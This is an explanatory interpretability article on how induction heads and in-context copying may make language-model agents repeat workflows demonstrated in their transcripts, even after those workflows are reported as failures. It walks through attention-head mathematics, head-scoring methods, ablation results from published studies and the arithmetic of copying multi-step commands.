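# Induction heads and in-context copying as an explanation for repeated workflows in language models

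## What does it mean to explain repeated workflows by copying?

Language models that act as agents carry out tasks by issuing commands, and their input often contains a record of commands from an earlier attempt at the same task. The model will often issue those commands again in the same order. A workflow is an ordered sequence of steps that carries out a task, and a demonstrated workflow is one already present in the model's input. One proposed cause of the repetition is a copying circuit built around components called induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current text and make whatever followed it more likely. The proposal has drawn interest partly because agents sometimes repeat a procedure that the record reports as a failure, and simple matching and copying does not depend on how the earlier attempt ended.

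### From tokens to a choice of command

A language model works on tokens, which are integers standing for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, start from the chain rule, which splits the probability of a whole text into one factor per token:

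$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(t_k\mid c_k)$$

where $t_k$ is the $k$-th of the $n$ tokens and $c_k$ stands for all the tokens before it.

To produce text, software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A twenty-token command takes twenty such predictions, each depending on everything before it. Multiplying twenty probabilities gives an unwieldy number, so researchers usually add the natural logarithms of the probabilities. The sum is the string's log-probability, measured in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

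Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that keep a long vector of numbers at each token position and revise it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Two kinds of component do the adding. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time, while attention heads carry information from one position to another. At position $i$ a head adds

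$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}\,x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive and sum to one, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that training has fixed. The sum covers only the current position and earlier ones, so a head never looks ahead. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of the formula are separable, since the weights settle which positions the head reads and the matrix settles what it passes on. A copying head needs both halves to be right. It has to attend to the useful earlier token, and what it writes has to favour that token as the next output.

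At the last position, the model turns the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are too, and Ferrando and colleagues split them into contributions from each head, each feed-forward block and the original token. We can therefore measure how far a single head directly pushed the model towards `deploy` and away from `rollback` (treating each as one token). The gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens, so a head that widens the gap by 2 multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. This direct contribution can mislead, though, because later layers also take the head's output as input and may amplify or cancel it.

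### The agent's transcript and a running example

An agent is a model in a loop with a program that executes its commands. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. When the model's output requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends both the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again, until the model writes a message to the user instead. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, puts the same design into one line,

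$$C_{t+1}=C_t\oplus(a_t,o_t)$$

where $C_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the action that the model wrote, $o_t$ the observation that came back, and $\oplus$ means "append". Every past command therefore stays in the transcript token for token, right beside the environment's response to it.

This growth is limited by the context window, which is all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives its size as one million tokens for most current Claude models. Tool results count towards this limit. A workflow from hundreds of steps ago can therefore still be in the context verbatim. But once a Codex conversation passes a set length, the program replaces its input with a shorter substitute, which may no longer contain the exact tokens of old commands.

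Two transcripts might contain the same four commands: `pull` fetches the latest code, `test` runs its tests, `migrate` changes the structure of the database, and `deploy` releases the new version. The transcripts are identical until the report after `deploy`, which reads "deploy succeeded" in one and "deploy failed, service down" in the other. In both, the user then sets the same task again.

Let $w$ stand for the four commands, $C^{+}$ for the transcript that ends in success and $C^{-}$ for the one that ends in failure. The quantity of interest is

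$$D=\log P(w\mid C^{-})-\log P(w\mid C^{+})$$

A strongly negative $D$ means that the reported failure made repetition much less likely. If the model repeats the workflow with probability 0.60 after a reported success and 0.06 after a reported failure, $D$ is about −2.3 nats. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, $D$ is about −0.09 nats, and the report made almost no difference. This second pattern is outcome-insensitive repetition, in which the model is about as likely to repeat a demonstrated workflow after a reported failure as after a reported success. Gumaan uses the same subtraction for a single failed tool call and calls it the polarity contrast.

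There is no agreed threshold for a "small" difference, but it is reasonable to compare the difference with the effect of showing the workflow at all. Suppose the model would have chosen these four commands with probability 0.05 if the transcript had never contained them. Showing the workflow then raised their log-probability by about 2.5 nats, and the difference of 0.09 nats between the two versions is a few per cent of that. This comparison also guards against a trivial case, in which the difference in probability is small only because the model almost never repeats the workflow under either report.

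Two details complicate the measurement. First, the commands are separated by their output, which is new on the second run, so an experimenter has to hold that output fixed across the two versions. Second, most of the tokens in $w$ are nearly determined once a command has begun. The choice between repeating the demonstrated step and taking a different one occurs at the decision token, the first token where the two differ, for instance where `migrate` and `rollback` diverge. Summing over all the other tokens can obscure that choice.

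Outcome-insensitive repetition is not always a mistake. If a deployment fails because of a network fault that clears within a minute, running the same commands again is sensible. Running `migrate` again on a database that the first attempt left half changed can be a mistake. The definition covers both cases because it describes how behaviour depends on the report, not whether the behaviour is right.

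### Three claims that need different evidence

"The model is just copying" can mean that the model repeats the workflow, that it does so regardless of the outcome, or that induction heads cause the repetition. People discussing stuck agents easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Repetition is the easiest to observe, but it still needs a baseline. A model may well produce `pull`, `test`, `migrate`, `deploy` without a demonstration, because that is an ordinary order for releasing software. A fair test compares the result with a context that lacks the demonstration or, better, one that demonstrates an unusual order, to see whether the model follows that too. The baseline can be surprisingly high. When Gumaan deleted a failed call from the transcript before the model tried again, exact repeats were 2.6 times as frequent as with the standard transcript.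 The deletion returned the model to the context that had led to the bad call, and it made the call again without a copy to read.

To show that a model repeats a command regardless of its outcome, an experimenter needs matched transcripts that differ only in the reported outcome. Gumaan built the counterfactual success message from the failing call's own arguments, because a stock message naming a different person or file would have introduced an inconsistency that the model could react to. The messages in the deployment example are not fully matched, since "deploy failed, service down" is longer than "deploy succeeded" and also mentions a consequence. Gumaan also added a neutral version, in which the environment acknowledges the call without indicating how it went. Comparing the neutral version with a transcript that contains no attempt isolates the effect of having the command in the transcript,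 and comparing the failure version with the neutral one isolates the effect of reporting failure. An experimenter cannot separate these two effects using a log of agents that got stuck in loops, because it contains no run in which the same commands succeeded.

Neither comparison looks inside the network. If a command's presence in the transcript is enough to raise its probability, something in the model is copying it, but a behavioural experiment cannot show which components do the copying, or whether a few heads or hundreds of parts are involved. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Finding such heads shows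 that the model can copy this way, and finding them active during a repeated workflow adds a correlation. Establishing causation requires an intervention. Ablation removes a head's contribution to show what depends on it, while activation patching inserts an internal value from one run into another to locate where a difference in behaviour arises.

Olsson and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as its context gets longer. They rate the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large ones. They score in-context learning by comparing prediction error at the 500th token of a text with error at the 50th, averaged over many texts. This score is only indirectly related to repeated workflows, because a head could greatly affect the average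 while having little effect on whether an agent types `migrate` again.

Either claim can be true without the other. Induction heads might strongly promote repetition in both versions of the deployment transcript while other components respond to "service down" and outweigh them. Copying would then be real, but the behaviour would still depend on the outcome. Or a model might repeat the four commands regardless of the report because its training or instructions favour that order, with copying heads contributing little.

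### Who wrote the demonstrated workflow

A user may paste the four commands into the context as an example, a memory system may retrieve them from an earlier task, or the model may have issued them itself a few turns ago. The text could be identical in all three cases, but its position and label would differ. Bolin notes that items in the prompt have roles, which indicate how much weight their content should have, and that the user role ranks above the assistant role, which is used for the model's own messages.

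The reasons for repeating also differ. A model that repeats a workflow from the user's message may be following it as an instruction. A workflow from the model's own earlier turns is usually one the model was already likely to produce, and it may be likely again for the same reasons. Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing the earlier action themselves and placing it in the model's turn, as Gumaan does with fixed edits to correct calls. They are then studying an action attributed to the model rather than one it produced, which is close to the real situation but not quite the same.

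Memory also complicates the explanation, because a retrieved record may or may not include the outcome. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that retrieve past executions and use them as demonstrations. They found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the new output resembles the stored output, and that errors carry over too. An agent that answers questions about health records scored 13% when it stored every past execution, 17% with a fixed set of records, and 39% when it stored only executions that matched the known answer. This is good evidence of repetition, but it has little bearing on outcome-insensitivity, since each record contains a task and an execution but no verdict for the agent to use.

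Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, store each execution with its outcome and contrast these raw records with rules that an agent infers from them. A remembered rule such as "always migrate before deploying" could lead an agent to repeat a workflow without containing any of its commands, which leaves much less text to copy literally. Wang and colleagues also describe a loop in which a faulty rule influences an execution, and the record of that execution then leads the agent to infer the same rule. Deleting the original rule does not remove the record. They report associations consistent with this loop but do not claim to have proved it.

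Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that the share of attention going to the model's own earlier replies grew steadily as the context lengthened, while the share going to user input stayed roughly level. They interpret this as models treating their past replies as examples to imitate. The measure averages over all the heads in a layer, so it can't separate induction heads from the others.

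The clearest evidence of how much the source can matter comes from an experiment on plain mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the success rate with the error in the model's reply to the rate with it in the user's message. A model that recovers 80% of the time from an error in the user's message and 28% of the time from one in its own reply therefore has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%. These errors were wrong answers and faulty derivations, not workflows, and the effect looks smaller for mistakes that models had made unprompted. When those mistakes were presented as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3%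 and 10.8% of them. Tsui also notes that the design cannot separate the effect of whose words they are from the effect of where they appear in the conversation. Still, the large difference between the two placements is a reason not to apply a repetition rate measured on user demonstrations to an agent's own history, or either rate to memory, without measuring again.

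## How does an induction head find and continue an earlier pattern?

Suppose a model's context contains `test` followed by `migrate`, and `test` later appears again as the latest token. An induction head attends from the second `test` to the earlier `migrate` and raises the logit of `migrate`. One attention head can't do this alone. A head weights each position by comparing the vector there with the vector at the current position. When text enters the network, the vector at `migrate` contains that token and perhaps its position number, but no information that `test` came just before. The circuit therefore needs two heads in different layers. Olsson and colleagues found that ordinary models with one layer never form induction heads.

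### A record of the preceding token

The first component is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it and writes a transformed copy of the previous token. The vector at `migrate` then contains both `migrate` and a record that the preceding token was `test`. These need not interfere because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions of a residual stream that may have thousands, so it can write its record in directions the token doesn't use.

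Let $e_j$ be the vector for the token at position $j$ as it enters the network. If the previous-token head attends entirely to the preceding position, and we ignore all other heads, the residual stream after it is

$$x_j=e_j+e_{j-1}W_{\text{prev}}$$

where $W_{\text{prev}}$ is the matrix that determines what the previous-token head writes.

The induction head sits in a later layer. It multiplies the current position's vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at each available position by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The attention score is the product of query and key, divided by the square root of $d_h$, the number of dimensions in the head. A softmax then turns the scores into weights:

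$$s_{i,j}=\frac{(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad a_{i,j}=\frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{i,m}}}$$

Substituting the expression for $x_j$ into the key, and keeping only the current token in the query, splits the score into two terms:

$$s_{i,j}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\left(e_iW_QW_K^{\top}e_j^{\top}+e_iW_QW_K^{\top}W_{\text{prev}}^{\top}e_{j-1}^{\top}\right)$$

The first term compares the current token with the token at position $j$. The second compares the current token with the one just before position $j$, and induction depends on this second term. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the keys. In an induction head, training has shaped the product of matrices in the second term so that the term is large when the two tokens it compares are the same. The token at position $j$ hardly affects the score,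 so the head would attend about as strongly to any other token that followed `test` as it does to `migrate`.

What the head then does to the prediction depends on its other half. Its direct contribution to the logits at position $i$ is

$$\Delta\ell_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{i,j}\,x_jW_{OV}W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts a residual-stream vector into one logit per vocabulary token. In a copying head, $W_{OV}W_U$ maps the vector for a token mainly onto that same token's logit. Plenty of heads do this without being induction heads. By a test based on the weights, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be copying heads. Those heads attend to earlier tokens that would be plausible next, going by learned statistics. An induction head needs no such statistics, since it selects a token by what preceded it in this particular context.

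When the current token had not appeared earlier, the induction heads in that study attended to a special marker at the start of the text. The vector a head picks up from such a position is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the prediction.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, have since found this circuit directly in trained weights. They trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to look up an item's label in a list of item-label pairs. The first layer's weights made each position attend to the one before it. The second layer's weights matched the current item against what the first layer had retrieved, and the output layer produced the label found there. In a further simplified model, they proved that training moves the weights along only 19 directions. In experiments, only three of these grew large, one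 for each of the three operations, and training just those three produced the circuit slightly sooner. The result is very clean, but the model was very artificial, since it kept the outputs of different layers in separate slots so that they could not mix.

The circuit also doesn't depend on particular tokens. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) replaced tokens with random vectors. The last vector in each example was correlated with just one earlier vector, and the model had to predict a transformed version of the vector that followed it. The matching vector and its successor were independent, so memorizing pairs could not help. Transformers that learned the task formed a previous-token head in an earlier layer and an induction head in a later one, both when the prediction error dropped. When the researchers froze the attention layers and retrained only the input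 and output layers on images of handwritten characters, the model adapted quickly.

There is at least one other way to build an induction head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, of an earlier head that attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position number to the current token. The induction head then adds one to this number and attends to that position. This works only in models that store position numbers in the residual stream. Both mechanisms produce the same behaviour, and Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on test sequences because analysing the weights is much harder in large models with feed-forward blocks.

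### From attention weight to probability

In this example with invented numbers, the context is a start marker followed by the tokens `test`, `migrate`, `deploy`, `test`, and the model has to predict the next token. The induction head gives a score of 6 to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, 3 to the start marker, and 0 to every other position.

| Position | Token | Recorded preceding token | Score | Attention weight |
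|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 3 | 0.047 |
| 2 | `test` | start marker | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | `migrate` | `test` | 6 | 0.946 |
| 4 | `deploy` | `migrate` | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | `test` (current) | `deploy` | 0 | 0.002 |

The weight at position 3 is $e^6$ divided by the sum of the exponentials, or $403.4/426.5\approx0.946$. Without an earlier `test`, position 3 would also have scored 0, and the start marker would have received about 83% of the attention.

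Suppose that attending fully to a token raises its own logit by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. The head then adds $0.946\times3\approx2.84$ to the logit of `migrate`. Suppose also that the rest of the model gives `migrate` a logit of 1, `rollback` 2 and `deploy` 1, with all other tokens negligible. Without the induction head, `migrate` has a probability of $e^1/(e^1+e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.21, and `rollback` is the most likely token at 0.58. With the head, `migrate` rises to 0.82 and `rollback` falls to 0.13. The head multiplies the odds of `migrate` against `rollback` by $e^{2.84}$, about 17, but raises the log-probability of `migrate` by only 1.35 nats, because probabilities cannot exceed one.

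The same push does not always change the outcome. If the rest of the model had given `rollback` a logit of 6, the head would have lifted `migrate` from 0.7% to about 10%, and `rollback` would still be by far the most likely next token. The head's output is one term in a sum, so we cannot tell from a strong attention pattern alone whether the model will repeat the step.

### Scoring heads on random tokens

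Researchers find induction heads in a model with hundreds of heads or more by giving it a sequence of random tokens that repeats. In ordinary text, a head might attend to `migrate` because that word often follows `test` in software documentation. In a random sequence, no token makes any other more likely, so the model can predict the second copy only by using the first.

The prefix-matching score measures attention. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times and placed a start marker in front. The score is the average share of attention that a head gives to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If $R$ is the set of positions after the first copy, we can write it as

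$$\text{prefix-matching score}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\ \sum_{j\le i,\;t_{j-1}=t_i}a_{i,j}$$

A head that always attends to such tokens scores 1, and a head that never does scores 0.

To calculate the copying score, Olsson and colleagues ran the model on 25 random tokens without repetition and computed the head's direct effect on every logit. They subtracted the average effect and set negative values to zero, which left only the tokens whose logits the head raised by more than the average. They then compared the rise for the attended token with the rises for all tokens in the sample, and scaled the result to run from −1, where the head raises only other tokens, to 1, where it raises only the attended one.

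Some heads do well on only one of the two measures. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores, so they find the earlier continuation but do not promote it. Scores also vary among heads that qualify. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying, while another scored 0.85 and 0.20. The second head also attended to the right words when the model was translating between English, French and German.

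Exact matching also leaves out part of what these heads do. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealized rules. He measured how much of the performance lost by removing a head was recovered by each rule. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact single-token matches, and otherwise to the start marker, recovered only about 65%. Adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained. Scherlis noted that the output of the heads he studied partly copied tokens similar in meaning to the attended one.

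### The evidence from 2022

To test whether induction heads drive in-context learning in general, Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, ranging from one-layer networks to a model with 13 billion parameters. They saved copies of each model during training and measured how much better it predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this advantage rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and induction heads formed in the same period. The pattern held across model sizes, but it is a correlation, and for the larger models it rests on only 14 or 15 saved copies each. Olsson and colleagues also raise a possible common cause, which is that models may learn at that point to combine heads across layers, producing induction heads along with other useful circuits.

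The change made some predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the change, models were worse at predicting "Potter" there because they gave more probability to "Dursley". They became much better at predicting the last part of "Dursleys", which had already occurred several times. We would expect both effects from a mechanism that repeats whatever followed the last match.

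For one argument, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that the key at each position could include part of the key from the position before, which meant that an induction head no longer needed a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training than usual. For another argument, they removed heads one at a time from trained models of up to six layers. In models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had feed-forward blocks, removing induction heads clearly reduced in-context learning, but it was harder to tell whether these heads accounted for most of it, because feed-forward blocks can combine the outputs of several heads.

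They did not carry out these removals in the full-scale models, because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the model. There they relied on the timing, on individual heads such as the translating one, and on the similarity between the training curves of small and large models. They had an analysis of the weights showing how induction heads work, but only for small attention-only models.

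### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the effect of disabling induction heads in two open models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They scored every head for prefix matching on five sequences, each made of 50 random tokens repeated four times, and averaged the scores. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. Crosbie and Shutova then disabled the top 1% or 3% of heads (about 10 or 31 in Llama-3-8B) by replacing each head's output with its average over 500 samples of ordinary English. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

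The main tasks required the model to infer a rule from labelled examples. In the repetition task, sequences such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and sequences without the pattern, such as "Z E W F", had the label "Bar". The labels have no meaning that could help, so the model can only use the examples. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results with ten examples in the prompt:

| Accuracy on the repetition task | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
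|---|---|---|
| Full model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads disabled | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% disabled | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% of induction heads disabled | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% disabled | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Llama-3-8B's drop of 31.6 percentage points was the largest from disabling 1% of the heads in any of these tasks. The results depend a good deal on the task and the model. Given ten examples, Llama-3-8B was also 99.4% accurate at sorting word pairs by type, such as distinguishing a fruit and an animal from a piece of furniture and a profession. Disabling the top 1% of heads lowered that accuracy by only 3.2 points, although disabling 3% lowered it by 30. Disabling a random 3% of the heads also lowered accuracy in most of the tests, by up to 12.7 points, so it is important to compare the results with these random controls.

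Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples in the prompt improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks, compared with none. When the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences, disabling the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B removed 63.8% of that improvement, while disabling random heads removed 11.8%. On sentiment classification, disabling the top heads made accuracy with ten examples lower than accuracy with none. On a hate-speech dataset, there was no clear difference between disabling induction heads and disabling random ones.

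Disabling a whole head doesn't show which part of its computation mattered. Crosbie and Shutova therefore kept the heads and blocked only their attention from each token to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3%, close to the effect of disabling them. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it usually hurt performance more than disabling the heads did. This is good evidence that the heads contribute through these connections. It is weaker evidence about how they choose between labels, because every label in the examples had followed a colon, and the model also answers after a colon. The block therefore cut off attention from that final colon to correct and incorrect labels alike.

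Together these experiments extend the causal evidence to models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, which are still small by 2026 standards. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge limits to the experiments. They selected heads by prefix matching alone, without confirming the underlying circuit, so some of the heads may match without copying. Disabling one group of heads doesn't rule out contributions from other mechanisms, such as function vector heads, whose output represents the task. Removing a head can also disrupt later components that rely on it. Labelling letter sequences is quite different from choosing an agent's next command.

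### When a token has had several successors

The simple circuit matches only the current token, which is not enough when that token has been followed by different things. In the labelling tasks, the current token is a colon, and earlier colons preceded both "Foo" and "Bar". A head that matched only the colon would attend to both labels, but in an example that Crosbie and Shutova examined, a high-scoring head in Llama-3-8B attended mainly to the correct one. The same problem can occur in agent transcripts. An agent's first attempt might contain `pull`, `test`, `migrate`, and a later attempt `restore`, `test`, `rollback`. If the context now ends in `pull`, `test`, matching only the last token gives `migrate` and `rollback` equal scores.

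With equal scores, the attention splits evenly and the head raises both logits by the same amount. This makes both tokens more likely relative to all others, but not relative to each other. If one continuation has occurred more often, the head favours it. For example, if `migrate` had followed `test` three times and `rollback` once, `migrate` would get three quarters of the attention. In the invented example above, where full attention adds 3 to a token's logit, the head would raise the logit for `migrate` by 1.5 more than the logit for `rollback`, multiplying the odds of `migrate` over `rollback` by about 4.5.

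A longer match can favor one candidate over another. Elhage and colleagues observed that some two-layer models develop an earlier head that attends slightly further back than the preceding token, which presumably lets induction heads match more than one token. Suppose that matching `pull` as well as `test` adds 2 to the attention score for `migrate`. If each continuation occurs once, `migrate` then gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the attention of `rollback`. The attention is split 88% to 12%, which puts the logit for `migrate` ahead by about 2.3.

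Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied how five induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, responded to a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times in a row. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. A fourth also spread its attention over the repetitions but included the tokens around each match. When the researchers scrambled the word order of the third repetition, the two heads that spread their attention almost stopped attending to it, even though it contained the same tokens.

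In a harder test, Saanum and Schulz made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each one three times in mixed order. Each token's successor depended on the version, so matching a single token could not identify the right successor. Most of the heads attended more to successors from the matching version. One head spread its attention across versions during the first three phrases, then concentrated on the matching version. Saanum and Schulz suggest that an adaptive learning mechanism, perhaps using prediction errors, causes this change. Part of the change may have a simpler explanation, because early in the sequence there is often no earlier copy of the current version to attend to.

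In the two attempts above, a head that attends most to the latest occurrence would promote `rollback`, one that attends most to the first would promote `migrate`, and one that also matches the preceding token would promote `migrate` because of `pull`. A model can contain all three kinds of head. Saanum and Schulz recorded only attention, so their results do not show which attention pattern the model's output follows when the heads' contributions to the logits are added together.

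## Can copying one token at a time reproduce a sequence of steps?

An induction head promotes one token at a time, but it needs no extra mechanism to continue through a workflow of dozens of tokens, because each token the model writes becomes the current token for the next prediction. Once the model has written `migrate` after `test`, the head promotes `deploy` in the same way. The head searches the context again at every token, and the latest tokens determine where it attends, so it doesn't store the workflow or count the steps.

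### How the match grows

Suppose for now that each command is one token and there is no tool output between commands. The user words the request differently the second time, and the model writes `pull` for reasons unrelated to copying. From then on, each copied command extends the run of tokens that matches the earlier attempt. The longer run helps a head that matches several tokens, but not one that matches only the latest token.

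The table extends the invented scores from the previous section. A one-token match scores 6, each further matching token adds 2, the start marker scores 3, and 1,000 other positions score 0.

| End of the context | Matching tokens | Score | Attention to the successor | Token promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pull` | 1 | 6 | 28% | `test` |
| `pull` `test` | 2 | 8 | 75% | `migrate` |
| `pull` `test` `migrate` | 3 | 10 | 96% | `deploy` |

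In the five-token example, a one-token match received about 95% of the attention. Here it receives 28%, because every position with a score of 0 still adds 1 to the softmax total. Longer matches therefore matter more in long transcripts.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured a similar effect in the output of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They repeated a sentence of random tokens up to 20 times, keeping some tokens fixed and randomly replacing the rest each time. When two adjacent tokens stayed fixed, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens stood between the two, it rose to only about 0.2, however far apart they were. Keeping three or four tokens fixed strengthened the effect. These results fit a mechanism that combines evidence from several earlier tokens,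 although Yan and colleagues did not test which heads were responsible.

### How long a copy survives

Let $p$ be the probability that the model copies a token correctly, given that it has copied all the previous ones correctly. If $p$ is the same for every token, the chain rule gives the probability that $n$ tokens come out intact:

$$P(\text{intact})=p^n$$

For 60 tokens, $0.99^{60}$ is about 0.55 and $0.999^{60}$ about 0.94. Small differences in $p$ therefore matter a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

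$$n_s\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99 at each step, the chance of an intact copy falls to one half after about 69 tokens. At 0.999, this takes about 693 tokens. These figures assume that the software samples each token according to its probability. If it always picks the most likely token, the copy stays intact as long as the correct token ranks first at every step, whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99.

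In practice, $p$ is unlikely to be constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and integers and had them add one word's value to a running total at each turn. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, except in models that reasoned before answering. Keeping a running total is harder than copying, so these rates don't apply to copying commands, but they show that a model's accuracy on the first step can be a poor guide to its accuracy on later steps.

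### Where the choice between steps lies

Some tokens in a copied command are also much harder to predict than others. Spelling and syntax nearly determine most of them, so the model chooses between steps at the decision token.

Suppose a 60-token workflow contains four decision tokens, one per command, and the model copies each of these with probability 0.86 and each of the other 56 tokens with probability 0.9999. It then copies the whole sequence correctly about 54% of the time, almost the same as if every token had a probability of 0.99. Making the other 56 tokens certain would add only about 0.3 percentage points, while raising the four decision tokens to 0.99 would bring the figure to 96%. A high average copying rate is therefore weak evidence that induction heads choose the steps, since spelling and syntax could account for most of it.

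Researchers often measure how open a prediction is by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which for a choice between two tokens means that the likelier one has a probability of about 99.9%. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. Word endings and fragments of code were among the most predictable tokens.

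High entropy alone doesn't show that a token marks a decision, though. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens in reasoning text had a planning function. Many of the others could be choices of wording that don't change the plan.

The decision token can also come partway through a command. If the alternatives are `migrate --target staging` and `migrate --target production`, it comes after `--target`. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), two differently trained terminal agents both had low entropy at the first few tokens of a command. They diverged later, where arguments, flags and file paths tend to appear. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a tool that zooms in on part of an image. The coordinates had a mean entropy of 0.522, compared with 0.229 for the reasoning text.

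The first token of a function's name can still be a useful approximation of the full name. *Brief Is Better* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.84 over 200 tasks between an entropy measure based on the first token and one based on the full name. The approximation fails when candidate functions share a first token, as `math.circle_area` and `math.triangle_area` do.

The model can also choose its next step before it writes the command. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool call, in agents using a search engine or a Python interpreter. If the model writes "the tests pass, so I'll migrate the database" before issuing the command, the decision token may be in that sentence, where an experimenter who examines only the command would miss it.

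### What interrupts a literal copy

Tool output separates each command from the next, so a command doesn't directly follow the previous one. In many agent formats, it follows a marker that opens the tool call, and this marker is the same for every command. The first attempt therefore contains four identical markers, one each before `pull`, `test`, `migrate` and `deploy`. A head that matches only the marker promotes all four commands equally. To favour `migrate` after `test`, it needs information from before the marker.

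If `test` prints exactly the same output both times, a long enough match can extend back through the output to the command. If it prints "48 passed in 12.3s" the first time and "51 passed in 11.8s" the second, the exact match breaks at the numbers. Earlier text can still help, as the effect of separated tokens in the experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests, but probably less than an unbroken match would. Literal copying may therefore be weakest when the model chooses its next command, because that choice comes right after the output, which is the text most likely to have changed. This is an inference from the circuit and the transcript format, and none of these experiments measured it in an agent.

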